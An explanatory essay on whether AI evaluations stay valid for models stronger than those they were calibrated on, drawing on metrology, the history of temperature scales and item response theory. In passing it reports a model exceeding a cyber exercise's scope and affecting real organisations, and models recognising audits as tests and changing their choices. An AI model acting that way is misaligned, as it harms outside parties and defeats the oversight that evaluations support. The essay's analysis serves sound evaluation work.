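# Whether AI evaluations stay valid for models stronger than those they were calibrated on

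## The question and the measurement terms it needs

AI developers and outside institutes use tests called evaluations to find out what language models can do and how they behave. Test writers have to build an evaluation around the models that exist at the time. They pick tasks that are hard but not impossible for those models, and they check the scores against what they already know about them. Some months later a stronger model takes the same test, and a decision about safety may depend on its score. Whether the score still means what it used to mean is a question about measurement, and metrology, the science of measurement, has precise terms for it.

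The question came up with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules the company wrote for itself, requires stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASL), as models gain dangerous capabilities. One such capability is doing the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic tested for it with benchmark tasks, such as time series forecasting, training a language model and reinforcement learning for a four-legged robot, and set threshold scores in advance. A model that scored below the thresholds clearly did not need the fourth level, ASL-4. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the report that accompanied the release, the model roughly reached them. The tasks could then no longer show whether the model needed ASL-4, because reaching the thresholds did not prove it dangerous. Anthropic ruled out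 ASL-4 mainly on staff impressions of the model's long, complex work and on an internal survey.

Sixteen employees answered the survey. Five at first gave something other than the lowest-risk answer. After following up with them, Anthropic reported that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had grown more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. The conclusion was probably right, but METR's confidence in it rested on its separate tests of the model and on months of public use without a credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a risky field of science, rather than on Anthropic's evidence.

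### What evaluations produce and who uses the results

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model *can* do something that would make severe harm easier, such as helping to build a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a survey of practice among large AI developers, describes three common kinds. A relative assessment compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model already judged safe. A bottleneck assessment tests for a particular skill whose absence, experts think, keeps would-be attackers from succeeding, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work. A threat simulation measures the difference in novices' success rates at a harmless imitation of the attack with and without the model.

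The relative assessment takes the fewest resources of these methods, but it is also the first to stop applying as models become more capable. If a new model scores below an old one on every relevant measure, testers have already examined that level of capability and can apply the old model's verdict to the new one. The most capable model has no stronger predecessor to be compared with. For such models, the Forum recommends moving on to bottleneck tests and simulations, which take more resources and expert judgement.

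An alignment evaluation measures what a model *tends to* do when it has a choice, such as whether it deceives its users, sabotages work or oversteps its instructions. It usually produces a rate of bad behaviour and transcripts that investigators can read. Capability tests sometimes yield such evidence by accident. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions that went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

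Developers are the first to use all these results. For Opus 4.6, specialist teams at Anthropic wrote a report on the model's capabilities, another team criticised it, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive made the decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September, gives an example of such a decision. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon (a threshold it calls CB-1), but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one (CB-2). It therefore kept the biological safeguards of the previous Fable model. It also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

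### Five terms from metrology

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a body of eight international organisations, publishes the standard dictionary of measurement terms, the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM). The third edition dates from 2008, with corrections in 2012. A draft of the fourth, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), went to a vote between April and July 2026. Five of the third edition's terms matter most for AI evaluations, and an electrical thermometer, a metal probe whose resistance rises as it warms, can illustrate all of them.

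JCGM defines the *measurand* as the "quantity intended to be measured". The second edition had said "particular quantity subject to measurement", and the change matters because measuring a quantity can alter it. A cold thermometer placed in a small cup of hot tea cools the tea, so it shows the temperature of the cooled tea, while the drinker wanted to know how hot the tea was before. JCGM gives the example of a voltmeter that lowers the voltage of the battery under test, and notes that an engineer can calculate the undisturbed voltage from the internal resistances of the two devices.

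For Opus 4.6, the measurand was the ability to replace a junior researcher, but Anthropic measured success on a fixed set of research problems. AI tests can also disturb the thing they measure. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that investigators with access to the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 found that in 43% of audit transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this changes behaviour. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct for the disturbance as one can with a voltmeter.

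*Calibration*, as JCGM defines it, has two steps. The first establishes how an instrument's readings relate to known values supplied by standards, including the uncertainties in both. The second uses that relation to turn new readings into results. For example, an engineer puts a resistance thermometer in melting ice (0 °C) and reads 100 ohms, then in boiling water (100 °C) and reads 138.4 ohms. A straight line between the two points gives 0.384 ohms per degree, so she can then read 119.2 ohms as 50 °C. For an AI test, the first step means giving the tasks to people or models whose ability the testers already know from other evidence, and the second means reading a new model's score as a level of ability. Machine-learning researchers also use "calibration" in a separate sense, for the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

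The second step can be missing. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that the model's biology results had risen and asked what higher number would have crossed the CB-2 threshold, though he agreed that the model fell short of it. He said that Anthropic generally gathers a lot of data and then goes by "vibes", mostly with good results.

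JCGM defines a *measuring interval*, often called a measuring range, as the set of values that an instrument can measure with a stated uncertainty under defined conditions. It uses a separate term, *indication interval*, for the span of values that the instrument can display. A thermometer might display values up to 600 °C although its maker vouches for its accuracy only between 0 and 100 °C. The maker's evidence comes from the *calibration range*, the span over which someone has compared the instrument with references. Reading values outside that span is *extrapolation*.

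A benchmark can likewise give any score from 0 to 100%, but it can be used to distinguish models only within a narrower range of ability. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, Opus 4.6 scored about 100% when given 30 attempts at each, and *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique of the model's system card, quotes Anthropic's admission that it could no longer track progress with existing cyber benchmarks. Anthropic's staff survey had a similar limit at the bottom of its scale. The most reassuring answer available was that the model had less than a 50% chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. As METR pointed out, a respondent who chose it might have had any figure from 0 to 50% in mind, and supporting a claim of very low risk requires distinguishing between those figures.

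A result has *metrological traceability*, as JCGM defines it, if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations links it to a reference. Each calibration adds some uncertainty. A factory compares the probe with its own reference thermometer, which a calibration laboratory has compared with a better one, and the chain ends at a national institute with a reference such as the freezing point of a pure metal. For an AI score, the chain might run from an automated grader to the human experts whose marks it imitates, and then to evidence that work they rate highly succeeds in practice.

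For the Opus 4.6 survey, the traceability chain broke near its start. METR doubted that employees can judge a model's effect on their work, because its own controlled trials with software developers had shown such judgements to be unreliable. JCGM adds that even a complete chain does not guarantee that the uncertainty is small enough for the purpose or that no mistakes were made.

Finally, *measurement uncertainty* is a number for the spread of values one could reasonably attribute to the measurand, given the information used. JCGM's entry on the term includes systematic effects as well as the scatter of repeated readings. Suppose the probe's readings scatter with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C and the reference thermometer has an uncertainty of 0.2 °C. If the two are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, √(0.1² + 0.2²), or about 0.22 °C. A table of all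 such contributions is an uncertainty budget. Taking more readings reduces the contribution from scatter but not the one from the reference thermometer.

The AISI result shows how much of the uncertainty budget for an AI evaluation can come from sources other than scatter between runs. The rate was nine runs in 43, or 21%. If the runs were independent, a standard 95% interval would be about 11% to 35%. More runs would narrow that interval, but they would not show how the rate changes with the safeguards on, or on ordinary jobs for ordinary customers, which are the larger unknowns.

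Metrologists disagree about how to treat doubts of that kind. One proposal for the VIM's fourth edition would have defined uncertainty as "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement". Two thirds of the roughly 450 people who gave an opinion at a webinar in July 2025 liked it, though half also asked for more justification. JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) records that the working group kept the older, mathematical wording in its draft. Much of the uncertainty in AI evaluations is doubt in the proposed sense. For example, Anthropic explained its move from "very low" to "low" but gave no probability distribution.

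### Reliability, validity and range

A test is *reliable* if it gives the same result when repeated. Metrologists distinguish repeatability, which JCGM describes as agreement when conditions stay the same, from reproducibility, which is agreement when they change, for instance with another laboratory or operator. A test is *valid* if its result means what people take it to mean, so validity depends on how the result is used. JCGM notes that measurement presupposes a description of the quantity suited to the result's intended use. For example, a coding benchmark may be good for ranking two models but useless for showing that neither could run a research project.

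Validity also depends on the range. Suppose the probe's resistance follows a slightly bent curve, R = 100 + 0.39T − 0.00006T², where T is the temperature in degrees Celsius. This is close to how a real platinum probe behaves. The engineer's straight line agrees with the curve exactly at 0 and 100 °C, and between them it is always wrong by less than half a degree. She then puts the probe in a furnace at 600 °C. The resistance is 312.4 ohms, which her line converts to 553 °C. If she repeats the reading ten times, she gets 553 every time, so the thermometer is as reliable as before, but it reads 47 degrees too low. Metrologists call this model-form error, the error that comes from assuming the wrong equation. She could hardly have detected it from her calibration data, because the line and the curve are nearly the same over that range.

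AI tests could have the same problem. Programming skill varies a great deal among weak models, and those that do better on short coding tasks are probably better at research too. Once every new model solves the short tasks, the differences that matter may lie in judgement over weeks of work, which those tasks don't test. The relation between programming skill and research ability might still hold for stronger models, but no number of results from weaker models can show whether it does.

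The engineer needs knowledge from outside her original data, either the physics of the metal, which would give her the right curve, or another reference point higher on the scale. Metrologists used both to extend the temperature scale. No accepted equation describes a language model's ability to do research, and a higher reference point would have to be a stronger model whose abilities somebody had already established in another way. Disagreements about how far evaluation results can be extrapolated are largely about what can substitute for the missing equation or reference point.

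### How a test can fail above its range

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. These are two of at least six ways a test can go wrong on models stronger than those it was calibrated on. Fixing one problem can leave the others unsolved. If scores have stopped changing because the tasks are too easy, harder tasks will fix that, but they won't help graders who cannot judge the answers.

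- The items stop responding: once a model solves nearly all of them, further gains in ability leave the score where it was.
- The scale stretches, so that ten points near the top stand for a different amount of ability than ten points in the middle.
- The reference is too weak, as when experts have to mark work that is better than their own.
- The forecast uses the wrong curve, one that fits every weaker model and misses the stronger one.
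- The proxy parts from the danger, because the skill in the tasks no longer rises and falls with the harm that people are worried about.
- The model reacts to the test and behaves differently from the way it would in real use.

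## How metrologists extend a scale past its calibrated range

People have been extending the temperature scale for almost 300 years, and their mistakes are on record. In the eighteenth century the best thermometers used mercury, which freezes at about −38 °F and boils at about 675 °F, so they could not measure the cold of some Siberian winters or the heat of a pottery kiln.

### Frozen mercury and shrinking clay

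Johann Gmelin explored Siberia between 1733 and 1743 and reported a thermometer reading of −120 °F. According to NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of that name, Gmelin trusted the reading because a thermometer was "not subject to the same deception as the senses". But the mercury had frozen. The marks on the tube continued below mercury's freezing point, but they assumed that mercury shrinks by the same small amount for every degree of cooling. When mercury solidifies, it shrinks by about 3.5% all at once, as much as the liquid would over nearly 200 °C of cooling, so the column dropped far below the mark for the true temperature.

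It took about a century to find the temperature at which mercury thermometers stop working. Joseph Adam Braun froze mercury in St Petersburg in the winter of 1759–60, using nitric acid and snow. This proved that mercury could freeze but didn't establish its freezing point, because the obvious instrument for measuring it, a mercury thermometer, failed at that temperature. In 1781–82 Thomas Hutchins, at Fort Albany in what is now Canada, put a mercury thermometer inside a cylinder of mercury. The surrounding mercury froze first, while the mercury in the thermometer was still liquid and showed −40 °F.

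Nobody yet knew whether mercury shrinks evenly so close to its freezing point. In 1837 the French physicist Claude Pouillet compared an air thermometer with a thermocouple, which measures temperature by the electric current produced by a heated junction of two metals. The two instruments agreed down to the temperature of a paste containing dry ice. He then measured mercury's freezing point as −40.5 °C with the thermocouple, and six alcohol thermometers gave readings within half a degree of that. These readings were closer to one another than to the modern value of −38.8 °C.

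At the hot end, the English potter Josiah Wedgwood described a clay thermometer in 1782 for measuring the temperature of his kilns. Firing shrinks clay permanently. Wedgwood made clay cylinders half an inch across, fired one, let it cool and slid it along a channel that narrowed from 0.5 to 0.3 inch. The further it went, the hotter the kiln had been. The channel had 240 divisions, so one degree on Wedgwood's scale (°W) meant a shrinkage of 1/600 of the original width. Silver melted at 28 °W and cast iron at 130 °W.

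To convert those numbers to Fahrenheit, Wedgwood needed something he could measure in both ranges, and he chose the expansion of a silver block. Chaldecott's *Josiah Wedgwood (1730-95)* reconstructs the procedure from Wedgwood's papers. Between spring water at 50 °F and boiling water at 212 °F, the silver expanded by 8 divisions on a second gauge, or 20.25 °F per division. Between spring water and boiling mercury, which Wedgwood took to be at 600 °F, it expanded by 27.5 divisions, or 20 °F per division. The two figures were close, so he used 20.

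He then heated the silver and some clay pieces together in an oven. At a low red heat the silver stood at 66 divisions and the clay at 2.25 °W. In a hotter oven they stood at 92 divisions and 6.25 °W. So 4 °W matched 26 divisions, or 520 °F, and one Wedgwood degree equaled 130 °F. A straight line through the two readings puts 0 °W at 1,077.5 °F and silver's melting point at about 4,717 °F, compared with the modern figure of 1,763 °F. Cast iron's melting point came out at nearly 18,000 °F, which is hotter than the surface of the Sun, though cast iron melts at roughly 2,100 °F.

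Most of the error in Wedgwood's scale came from his assumption that clay shrinks in proportion to temperature. Chaldecott reproduces a twentieth-century curve for English china clay that is not straight between 600 and 1,000 °C. It departs most from a straight line just above 650 °C (about 1,200 °F), where Wedgwood took his readings. If the first reading was near 1,200 °F, the clay went from 2.25 °W to 28 °W over the next 560 °F or so, which is about 22 °F per Wedgwood degree instead of 130. Wedgwood had calibrated 4 degrees of his scale, and he extended the line 22 degrees beyond that range to reach silver and 124 degrees beyond it to reach cast iron.

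Wedgwood also used the wrong boiling point for mercury, 600 °F instead of 675. With the right figure, the silver would have given him almost 23 °F per division over the longer range and 20.25 over the shorter one, and the mismatch would have been a reason to doubt his silver scale. The scale passed his check because his reference value was wrong. But correcting that value alone would have made the final result worse, putting silver's melting point at about 5,350 °F. Clay also keeps shrinking for as long as it stays hot. Wedgwood thought five minutes was enough for full shrinkage, and he left his calibration pieces in the oven for hours.

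Chaldecott argues that nobody at the time could have demonstrated these faults, because there was no other way to measure such temperatures. Wedgwood tried to find one by building a version of the ice calorimeter, which Lavoisier and Laplace used to measure the heat in an object by the amount of ice it melted. Some of the meltwater froze again inside, and he lost confidence in the method. Ellen Embleton of the Royal Society notes that he went on using the clay thermometer in his factories. He did not need a correct conversion to Fahrenheit to compare one firing with another.

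### Does the extended scale still measure the same thing?

Chang gives two criteria for extending a concept's measurement into a new range. The first, conformity, requires the new standard to fit any meaning the concept already has there. A potter can often tell which of two kilns is hotter without a thermometer, so a kiln thermometer that ranked them the other way round would fail. The second, overlap, requires the old and new standards to give consistent results where both work. Wedgwood's silver scale nominally met both criteria, but its overlap with his clay scale consisted of only two readings. A straight line fits any two readings perfectly, so he would have needed at least a third to discover that the relationship between the scales was not linear.

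Chang also distinguishes five strategies. Wedgwood began with a disconnected scale, which had its own units and no link to Fahrenheit. He then used silver to connect the two, a strategy called patching, and Chang compares the result to a bridge made of "three twisted planks". Another strategy, the whole-range standard, uses one instrument at all temperatures, so no scales need to be connected. Alcohol was a candidate for the cold end and platinum for the hot end, but alcohol agreed poorly with mercury and air where their ranges overlapped, and platinum melts at high enough temperatures.

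Leapfrogging means establishing a law in the familiar range and extrapolating it into the new one. Makers of metal thermometers did this when they assumed that very hot platinum expands by the same rule as cooler platinum. Theoretical unification means finding a theory that explains why different instruments measure the same quantity. AI testing has versions of some of these methods. A new benchmark with its own percentage score is a disconnected scale, researchers patch benchmarks together through shared questions or shared models, and forecasters leapfrog when they extrapolate from weak models to strong ones.

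The physicist Percy Bridgman objected to the idea that one concept simply continues into the new range. In his Harvard laboratory, he produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. All existing pressure gauges broke down there, and he had to devise new ones as he went (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Operationalism*, 2009). In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), he argued that a concept is nothing more than the set of operations by which we measure it. On this view, length by ruler and length by a surveyor's sightlines are two concepts, and we give them one name because nobody has yet found a numerical difference between them.

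Bridgman thought that agreement between two methods where their ranges overlap was only a practical reason to use the same name for what they measure. More accurate experiments might some day show that methods which agree in ordinary conditions give different results in unfamiliar ones. On this view, Wedgwood's 4,717 °F was a good measurement of how much his clay had shrunk, but it was a mistake to call it a Fahrenheit temperature.

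Few philosophers accept Bridgman's theory in its strict form. If the method of measurement defines the concept, nobody can ask whether a method is valid, because every method is correct by definition. Carl Hempel also objected that science would break up into endless separate concepts of length and temperature, when one of its aims is to connect them. Chang points out that people do use concepts in conditions where their instruments fail. Wedgwood converted his scale, and others disputed the conversion, because they all believed that a kiln had a temperature in the ordinary sense.

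The practical half of Bridgman's objection is harder to dismiss. Agreement in the overlap is weak evidence of what happens outside it unless we have some reason to think both methods still measure the same thing there.

Chang's reply relies on agreement among several methods. Chaldecott collected later workers' values for silver's melting point, and this table includes some of them.

| Year | Who | Method | Melting point of silver (°F) |
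|---|---|---|---|
| 1782 | Wedgwood and Alchorne | Clay, linked to Fahrenheit through silver | 4,717 |
| 1810 | Guyton | Clay, linked to Fahrenheit through a platinum thermometer | 1,893 |
| 1821 | Daniell | Expansion of a platinum bar | 2,233 |
| 1827 | Prinsep | Melting of alloys, measured with an air thermometer | 1,830 |
| 1830 | Daniell | Expansion of a platinum bar, improved design | 1,873 |
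| 1836 | Pouillet | Thermocouple calibrated against an air thermometer | 1,832 |
| 1879 | Violle | Calorimetry | 1,749 |
| 1968 | International scale | | 1,763 |

None of the rival methods had better foundations than Wedgwood's at first. Using a platinum thermometer required assuming that platinum expands evenly, and calorimetry required assuming that warming a metal by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature. Even in the 1840s, Henri Regnault's careful tests of air thermometers stopped at about 340 °C. According to NYU's notes, the main strength of these methods was that they agreed with one another, while Wedgwood's disagreed with them.

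This looks circular, since platinum and the calorimeter are each trusted because they agree with the other. Chang accepts that agreement is not strict proof, but treats it as a guide to improving all the methods together. He borrows Otto Neurath's image of sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea. This seems a fair description of what happened, but agreement counts for less when methods share a weakness. Prinsep's and Pouillet's results were within 2 °F of each other, but both relied on air thermometers and both were almost 70 °F too high.

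### How uncertainty grows under Planck's law

National laboratories now use the International Temperature Scale of 1990 (ITS-90), a set of procedures for calibrating practical thermometers so that their readings are as close as possible to true thermodynamic temperature. International scales have used thermal radiation for the highest temperatures since the first one in 1927 (Machin 2026, *The emergence of temperature scales*). ITS-90 uses it from the freezing point of silver upward, which is 1,234.93 K (kelvins are the same size as Celsius degrees but start from absolute zero).

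The method is a leapfrog with very good physics behind it. Hot objects glow, and Planck's law gives the brightness L of an ideal glowing object, called a blackbody, at any wavelength λ and temperature T. For red light and temperatures up to about 3,000 K, a simpler formula known as Wien's approximation is nearly exact:

L(T) ∝ exp(−c₂/λT)

Here c₂ is a physical constant, 0.014388 metre-kelvins. A laboratory measures the brightness of a blackbody at silver's freezing point and then the brightness of the source whose temperature it wants to know. Call the ratio of the second to the first r. Dividing one formula by the other and taking the logarithm gives

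1/T = 1/T_ref − (λ/c₂) ln r

where T_ref is the temperature of the reference point. Yoon, Saunders and colleagues (2018), in *Guide to the Realization of the ITS-90*, set out the procedure in full, with corrections for real filters and imperfect blackbodies. A laboratory may use gold or copper instead of silver, but in each case it extrapolates upwards from one point.

To find out what an error in that point does higher up, metrologists use the law of propagation of uncertainty. Suppose a result y depends on inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, whose errors are unrelated. Then

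u²(y) = (∂y/∂x₁)² u²(x₁) + (∂y/∂x₂)² u²(x₂) + …

where u is the standard uncertainty of each quantity. Each derivative is a sensitivity coefficient, the amount by which the result changes when that input changes by one unit. The rule for combining a probe's scatter with the uncertainty of its reference thermometer, √(0.1² + 0.2²), is the case where both coefficients equal 1.

For the reference temperature, hold r and λ fixed and differentiate the equation for 1/T. The left side gives −dT/T² and the right side gives −dT_ref/T_ref². Therefore dT/dT_ref = (T/T_ref)², and

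u(T) ≈ u(T_ref) (T/T_ref)²

In *The Realization and the Dissemination of the Detector-Based Kelvin*, Yoon, Gibson and colleagues put the uncertainty of the silver point in ITS-90 at 0.08 K, at a confidence level of roughly 95%, and the uncertainty at 2,747 K at 0.4 K. This fivefold increase is close to the square of T/T_ref, which is 2.22 at 2,747 K with silver as the reference and about 4.9 when squared.

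The other inputs have their own coefficients. Machin, Anhalt and colleagues (2012) list typical standard uncertainties for a thermometer that works at a wavelength of 650 nanometres and uses gold (1,337.33 K) as its reference. Putting their figures into the propagation law at 2,747 K gives the following uncertainty budget.

| Source of uncertainty | Size | Sensitivity at 2,747 K | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
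| Temperature of the gold point | 0.034 K | 4.22 K per K | 0.143 K |
| Wavelength | 0.014 nm | 4.45 K per nm | 0.062 K |
| Signal from the unknown source | 0.018% | 3.41 K per 1% | 0.061 K |
| Signal from the gold point | 0.011% | 3.41 K per 1% | 0.037 K |
| Combined | | | 0.17 K |

About 70% of the combined variance (the square of 0.17 K) comes from the reference temperature, so a better detector would help much less than a more accurate reference temperature for gold. The total uncertainty is still small for a reading at twice the temperature of the only calibration point. But it assumes that Planck's law is correct, and the budget includes no uncertainty for that assumption.

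### Turning extrapolation into interpolation

Laboratories long had no reliable fixed point above the freezing point of copper, 1,357.77 K. Around 2000, researchers began to develop new ones from mixtures of a metal and carbon that melt at a sharp, repeatable temperature. Palladium–carbon melts at about 1,765 K, platinum–carbon at 2,011 K, rhenium–carbon at 2,747 K and tungsten carbide–carbon at 3,022 K.

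A second fixed point at the top changes the arithmetic. For two fixed points T₁ and T₂, Machin and colleagues give these sensitivity coefficients:

∂T/∂T₁ = T(T − T₂) / [T₁(T₁ − T₂)]

∂T/∂T₂ = T(T − T₁) / [T₂(T₂ − T₁)]

With copper as T₁ and rhenium–carbon as T₂, the coefficients at 2,000 K are 0.79 and 0.34, so an error in either fixed point shrinks in the result. At 2,747 K they are 0 and 1, so an error in the rhenium–carbon point passes through unchanged and an error in the copper point has no effect. At 3,300 K, above both points, they are −0.97 and 1.68. An error in the rhenium–carbon point therefore grows, but by much less than the factor of 7.1 that applies to an error in the silver point when silver is used alone.

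All this requires knowing the temperature at which rhenium–carbon melts. If a laboratory gets it by extrapolating from silver, the new point is no more certain than the extrapolation. Yoon, Gibson and their co-workers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) avoided extrapolating by calibrating a radiation thermometer against measurements of optical power, which they traced to electrical power. They could then calculate a temperature from brightness without any fixed point. For silver and gold, their results were within 0.03 K of the ITS-90 values, with uncertainties of about 0.1 K.

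They then used a different method to measure a set of metal–carbon points whose temperatures Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) had already assigned by extrapolation on ITS-90. The two laboratories agreed within their combined uncertainties up to the highest of these points, near 2,750 K. The methods were not fully independent, since both use Planck's law. Testing the law itself requires different physics, such as the electrical noise in a hot conductor, which researchers have used to measure the freezing points of silver and palladium.

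### The error that propagation leaves out

A laboratory with several fixed points can fit a curve to them. Saunders, in *Propagation of Uncertainty for an Interpolated Radiation Thermometry Scale*, simulated this for a thermometer whose true behaviour he knew. He gave each fixed point an uncertainty of 0.1 °C and fitted an equation with three adjustable parameters to three, four, five and then ten points. Between the fixed points, the propagated uncertainty could be well below that of any single point, and it fell as he added more points. It rose quickly beyond the last point, at 2,474 °C. He concluded that such a scale is useful up to its highest fixed point "and perhaps a bit higher".

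Because he had simulated the thermometer, Saunders could also compare the equation's temperatures with the true ones. They differed by up to 0.2 °C. Even between the fixed points, this error roughly equalled or exceeded the propagated uncertainty. The equation assumes that a quantity called the effective wavelength varies linearly with 1/T, but over such a wide range the real relation is slightly curved.

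The propagation law cannot reveal this model-form error, because it only describes how errors in the inputs affect the result if the equation is correct. Wedgwood could have measured his clay to a thousandth of a degree W and still overestimated silver's melting point by thousands of degrees.

Adding a fourth parameter reduced the error to below 0.05 °C. With a better choice of the fourth term, Saunders reduced it to 0.01 °C between the fixed points and kept it under 0.02 °C up to 3,000 °C. The propagated uncertainty rose slightly because the same data had to determine four parameters instead of three, even though the equation had become more accurate.

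A single bad point can distort a more flexible curve. Lowe and Machin (2024), in *Low uncertainty thermodynamic temperature above the silver point using relative primary radiometry*, calibrated a thermometer at NPL with copper, cobalt–carbon, platinum–carbon and rhenium–carbon, and compared fits through different combinations of these points. A three-point fit through copper, cobalt–carbon and platinum–carbon diverged rapidly above platinum–carbon, and its error at rhenium–carbon was unreasonably large. The other three-point fits that included cobalt–carbon also went wrong somewhere. The three-point fit without cobalt–carbon and the fit through all four points stayed within 0.2 °C of the baseline.

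Lowe and Machin concluded that their cobalt–carbon measurement was suspect, perhaps because of impurities. They would have been much less likely to notice the problem with only the three lower points. To reach the tungsten carbide–carbon point, they used just two fixed points, copper and rhenium–carbon. They estimated the shape of the thermometer's filter from a separate measurement and the manufacturer's specification, which left one fewer parameter to determine from the fixed points.

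### Rules for reading beyond the range

None of the rules that follow from this practice is specific to temperature.

1. State the range. Anyone who publishes a reading should give the span over which they compared the instrument with references, and should label a reading outside it as an extrapolation.

2. Demand overlap, and enough of it to show a bend. This takes at least three comparisons, preferably spread across the region where both methods work.

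3. Add anchors above the values of interest, and establish them by a route that does not use the scale under test. It helps to have more anchors than the equation has parameters, because then one bad anchor can show up as a disagreement.

4. Budget for model-form error. One way is to fit several plausible equations that match the calibration data about equally well, extrapolate each of them and see how far apart they end up. Comparing a straight line with a gentle curve would have warned the engineer before she put her resistance thermometer in the furnace. The gap may still understate the error, since the right equation may not be among those tried.

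5. Prefer an extrapolation backed by a law that people have tested in other ways. Wedgwood drew a straight line, and so does ITS-90, very nearly, if one plots 1/T against the logarithm of brightness. Wedgwood got his slope from two oven readings. The slope in ITS-90 is λ/c₂, which a laboratory can know without having measured anything at the temperature in question. Forecasters who predict a stronger AI model's scores from those of weaker models have to fit their slopes, as Wedgwood did, so they depend more heavily on the other four rules.

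## What happens when a test becomes too easy or too hard

An exam for ten-year-olds cannot rank professional mathematicians, because nearly all of them would get full marks, and a university exam is too hard to rank ten-year-olds. Psychologists who design school and aptitude tests account for this with item response theory, which puts a test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty on one scale. AI researchers now apply the theory to language models to estimate the range of ability a test can measure.

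### How much one item can contribute

Call a model's ability θ and the difficulty of an item b, where an item is one question or task. In the version that Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use, the probability P that the model gets the item right is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

This is an S-shaped logistic curve. The model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the item's difficulty. The item's discrimination, a, sets how steep the curve is. With a = 1, the model succeeds 73% of the time on an item whose difficulty is one unit below its ability, 88% at two units below and 98% at four. With a = 2, it succeeds 88% of the time at one unit below.

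Researchers cannot observe these quantities directly, so they give many items to many models and look for the values that best explain the pattern of right and wrong answers. The scale has no natural zero or unit. For example, adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Researchers often set the average ability of the models to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.

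An item is most useful when nobody can predict the result. Its information, a number for how much the answer helps to pin down θ, is

I = a²P(1 − P)

A question gives the most information about a model's ability when the model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and the information shrinks towards zero as success or failure becomes certain. The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information from all the questions asked. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to decide when to stop asking a model questions.

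On a test of 100 equally difficult items with discrimination a = 1, each item gives 0.25 units of information about a model whose ability matches the difficulty. The total is 25, so the standard error is 1/√25, or 0.2. For a model four units above the difficulty, the probability of a correct answer, P, is 0.982, so each item gives 0.982 × 0.018, or about 0.0177. The total falls to 1.77 and the standard error rises to about 0.75. Getting back to 0.2 would take about 14 times as many items.

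| Ability above difficulty | Expected score out of 100 | Standard error | Items needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 0.20 | 100 |
| 2 | 88.1 | 0.31 | 238 |
| 4 | 98.2 | 0.75 | 1,415 |
| 6 | 99.8 | 2.01 | 10,136 |

The first two units of extra ability add 38 points to the score, and the last two add 1.6. Someone who only saw the scores might conclude that progress had stopped.

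Real benchmarks mix easy and hard items. If half of the 100 items kept their difficulty and the other half were four units harder, the standard error would be 0.27 at both levels, so the test would gain range and lose a little precision. As models improved, the easy items would be the first to stop distinguishing between them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes this pattern in the history of language benchmarks, where a fixed test loses precision as models improve even though the scoring is still correct.

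### Perfect scores and zeros

A model whose ability is four units above the difficulty of the items has about a 16% chance of getting all 100 right. If it does, the answers set no upper limit on its ability, because a higher ability always makes a perfect score more likely. Software can still estimate the model's ability by combining the answers with an assumption about how abilities are distributed, but after a perfect score the estimate depends heavily on that assumption.

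The lower bound is sound if the curve is right. A model 3.5 units above the items would get a perfect score one time in 20, and a weaker model would do so less often. A perfect score therefore supports, at 95% confidence, a lower bound of 3.5 units above the items. Anyone who publishes a saturated score should present it as a lower bound. Adding items of the same difficulty raises the bound slowly, and a perfect score on 1,000 items would only raise it to 5.8. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR's task suite had the same problem when Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of its hardest tasks.

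At the other end, the same arithmetic can turn a score of zero into an upper bound, 3.5 units below the items, but only if a and b are known. Estimating them requires models that sometimes succeed. If every model used for calibration scored near zero, there is no way to tell from the scores whether the items are too hard, have wrong answer keys or a missing file, or are graded by a program that rejects everything it receives.

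When a new model gets zero on a test that nobody has passed, the score is poor evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the test has never been shown to respond to that ability. If a human expert passes, that proves the tasks are possible, but it doesn't show that a model with half the necessary skill would score above zero. A test that has become too easy is less worrying in this respect, because it gave different scores to weaker and stronger models before scores reached the maximum.

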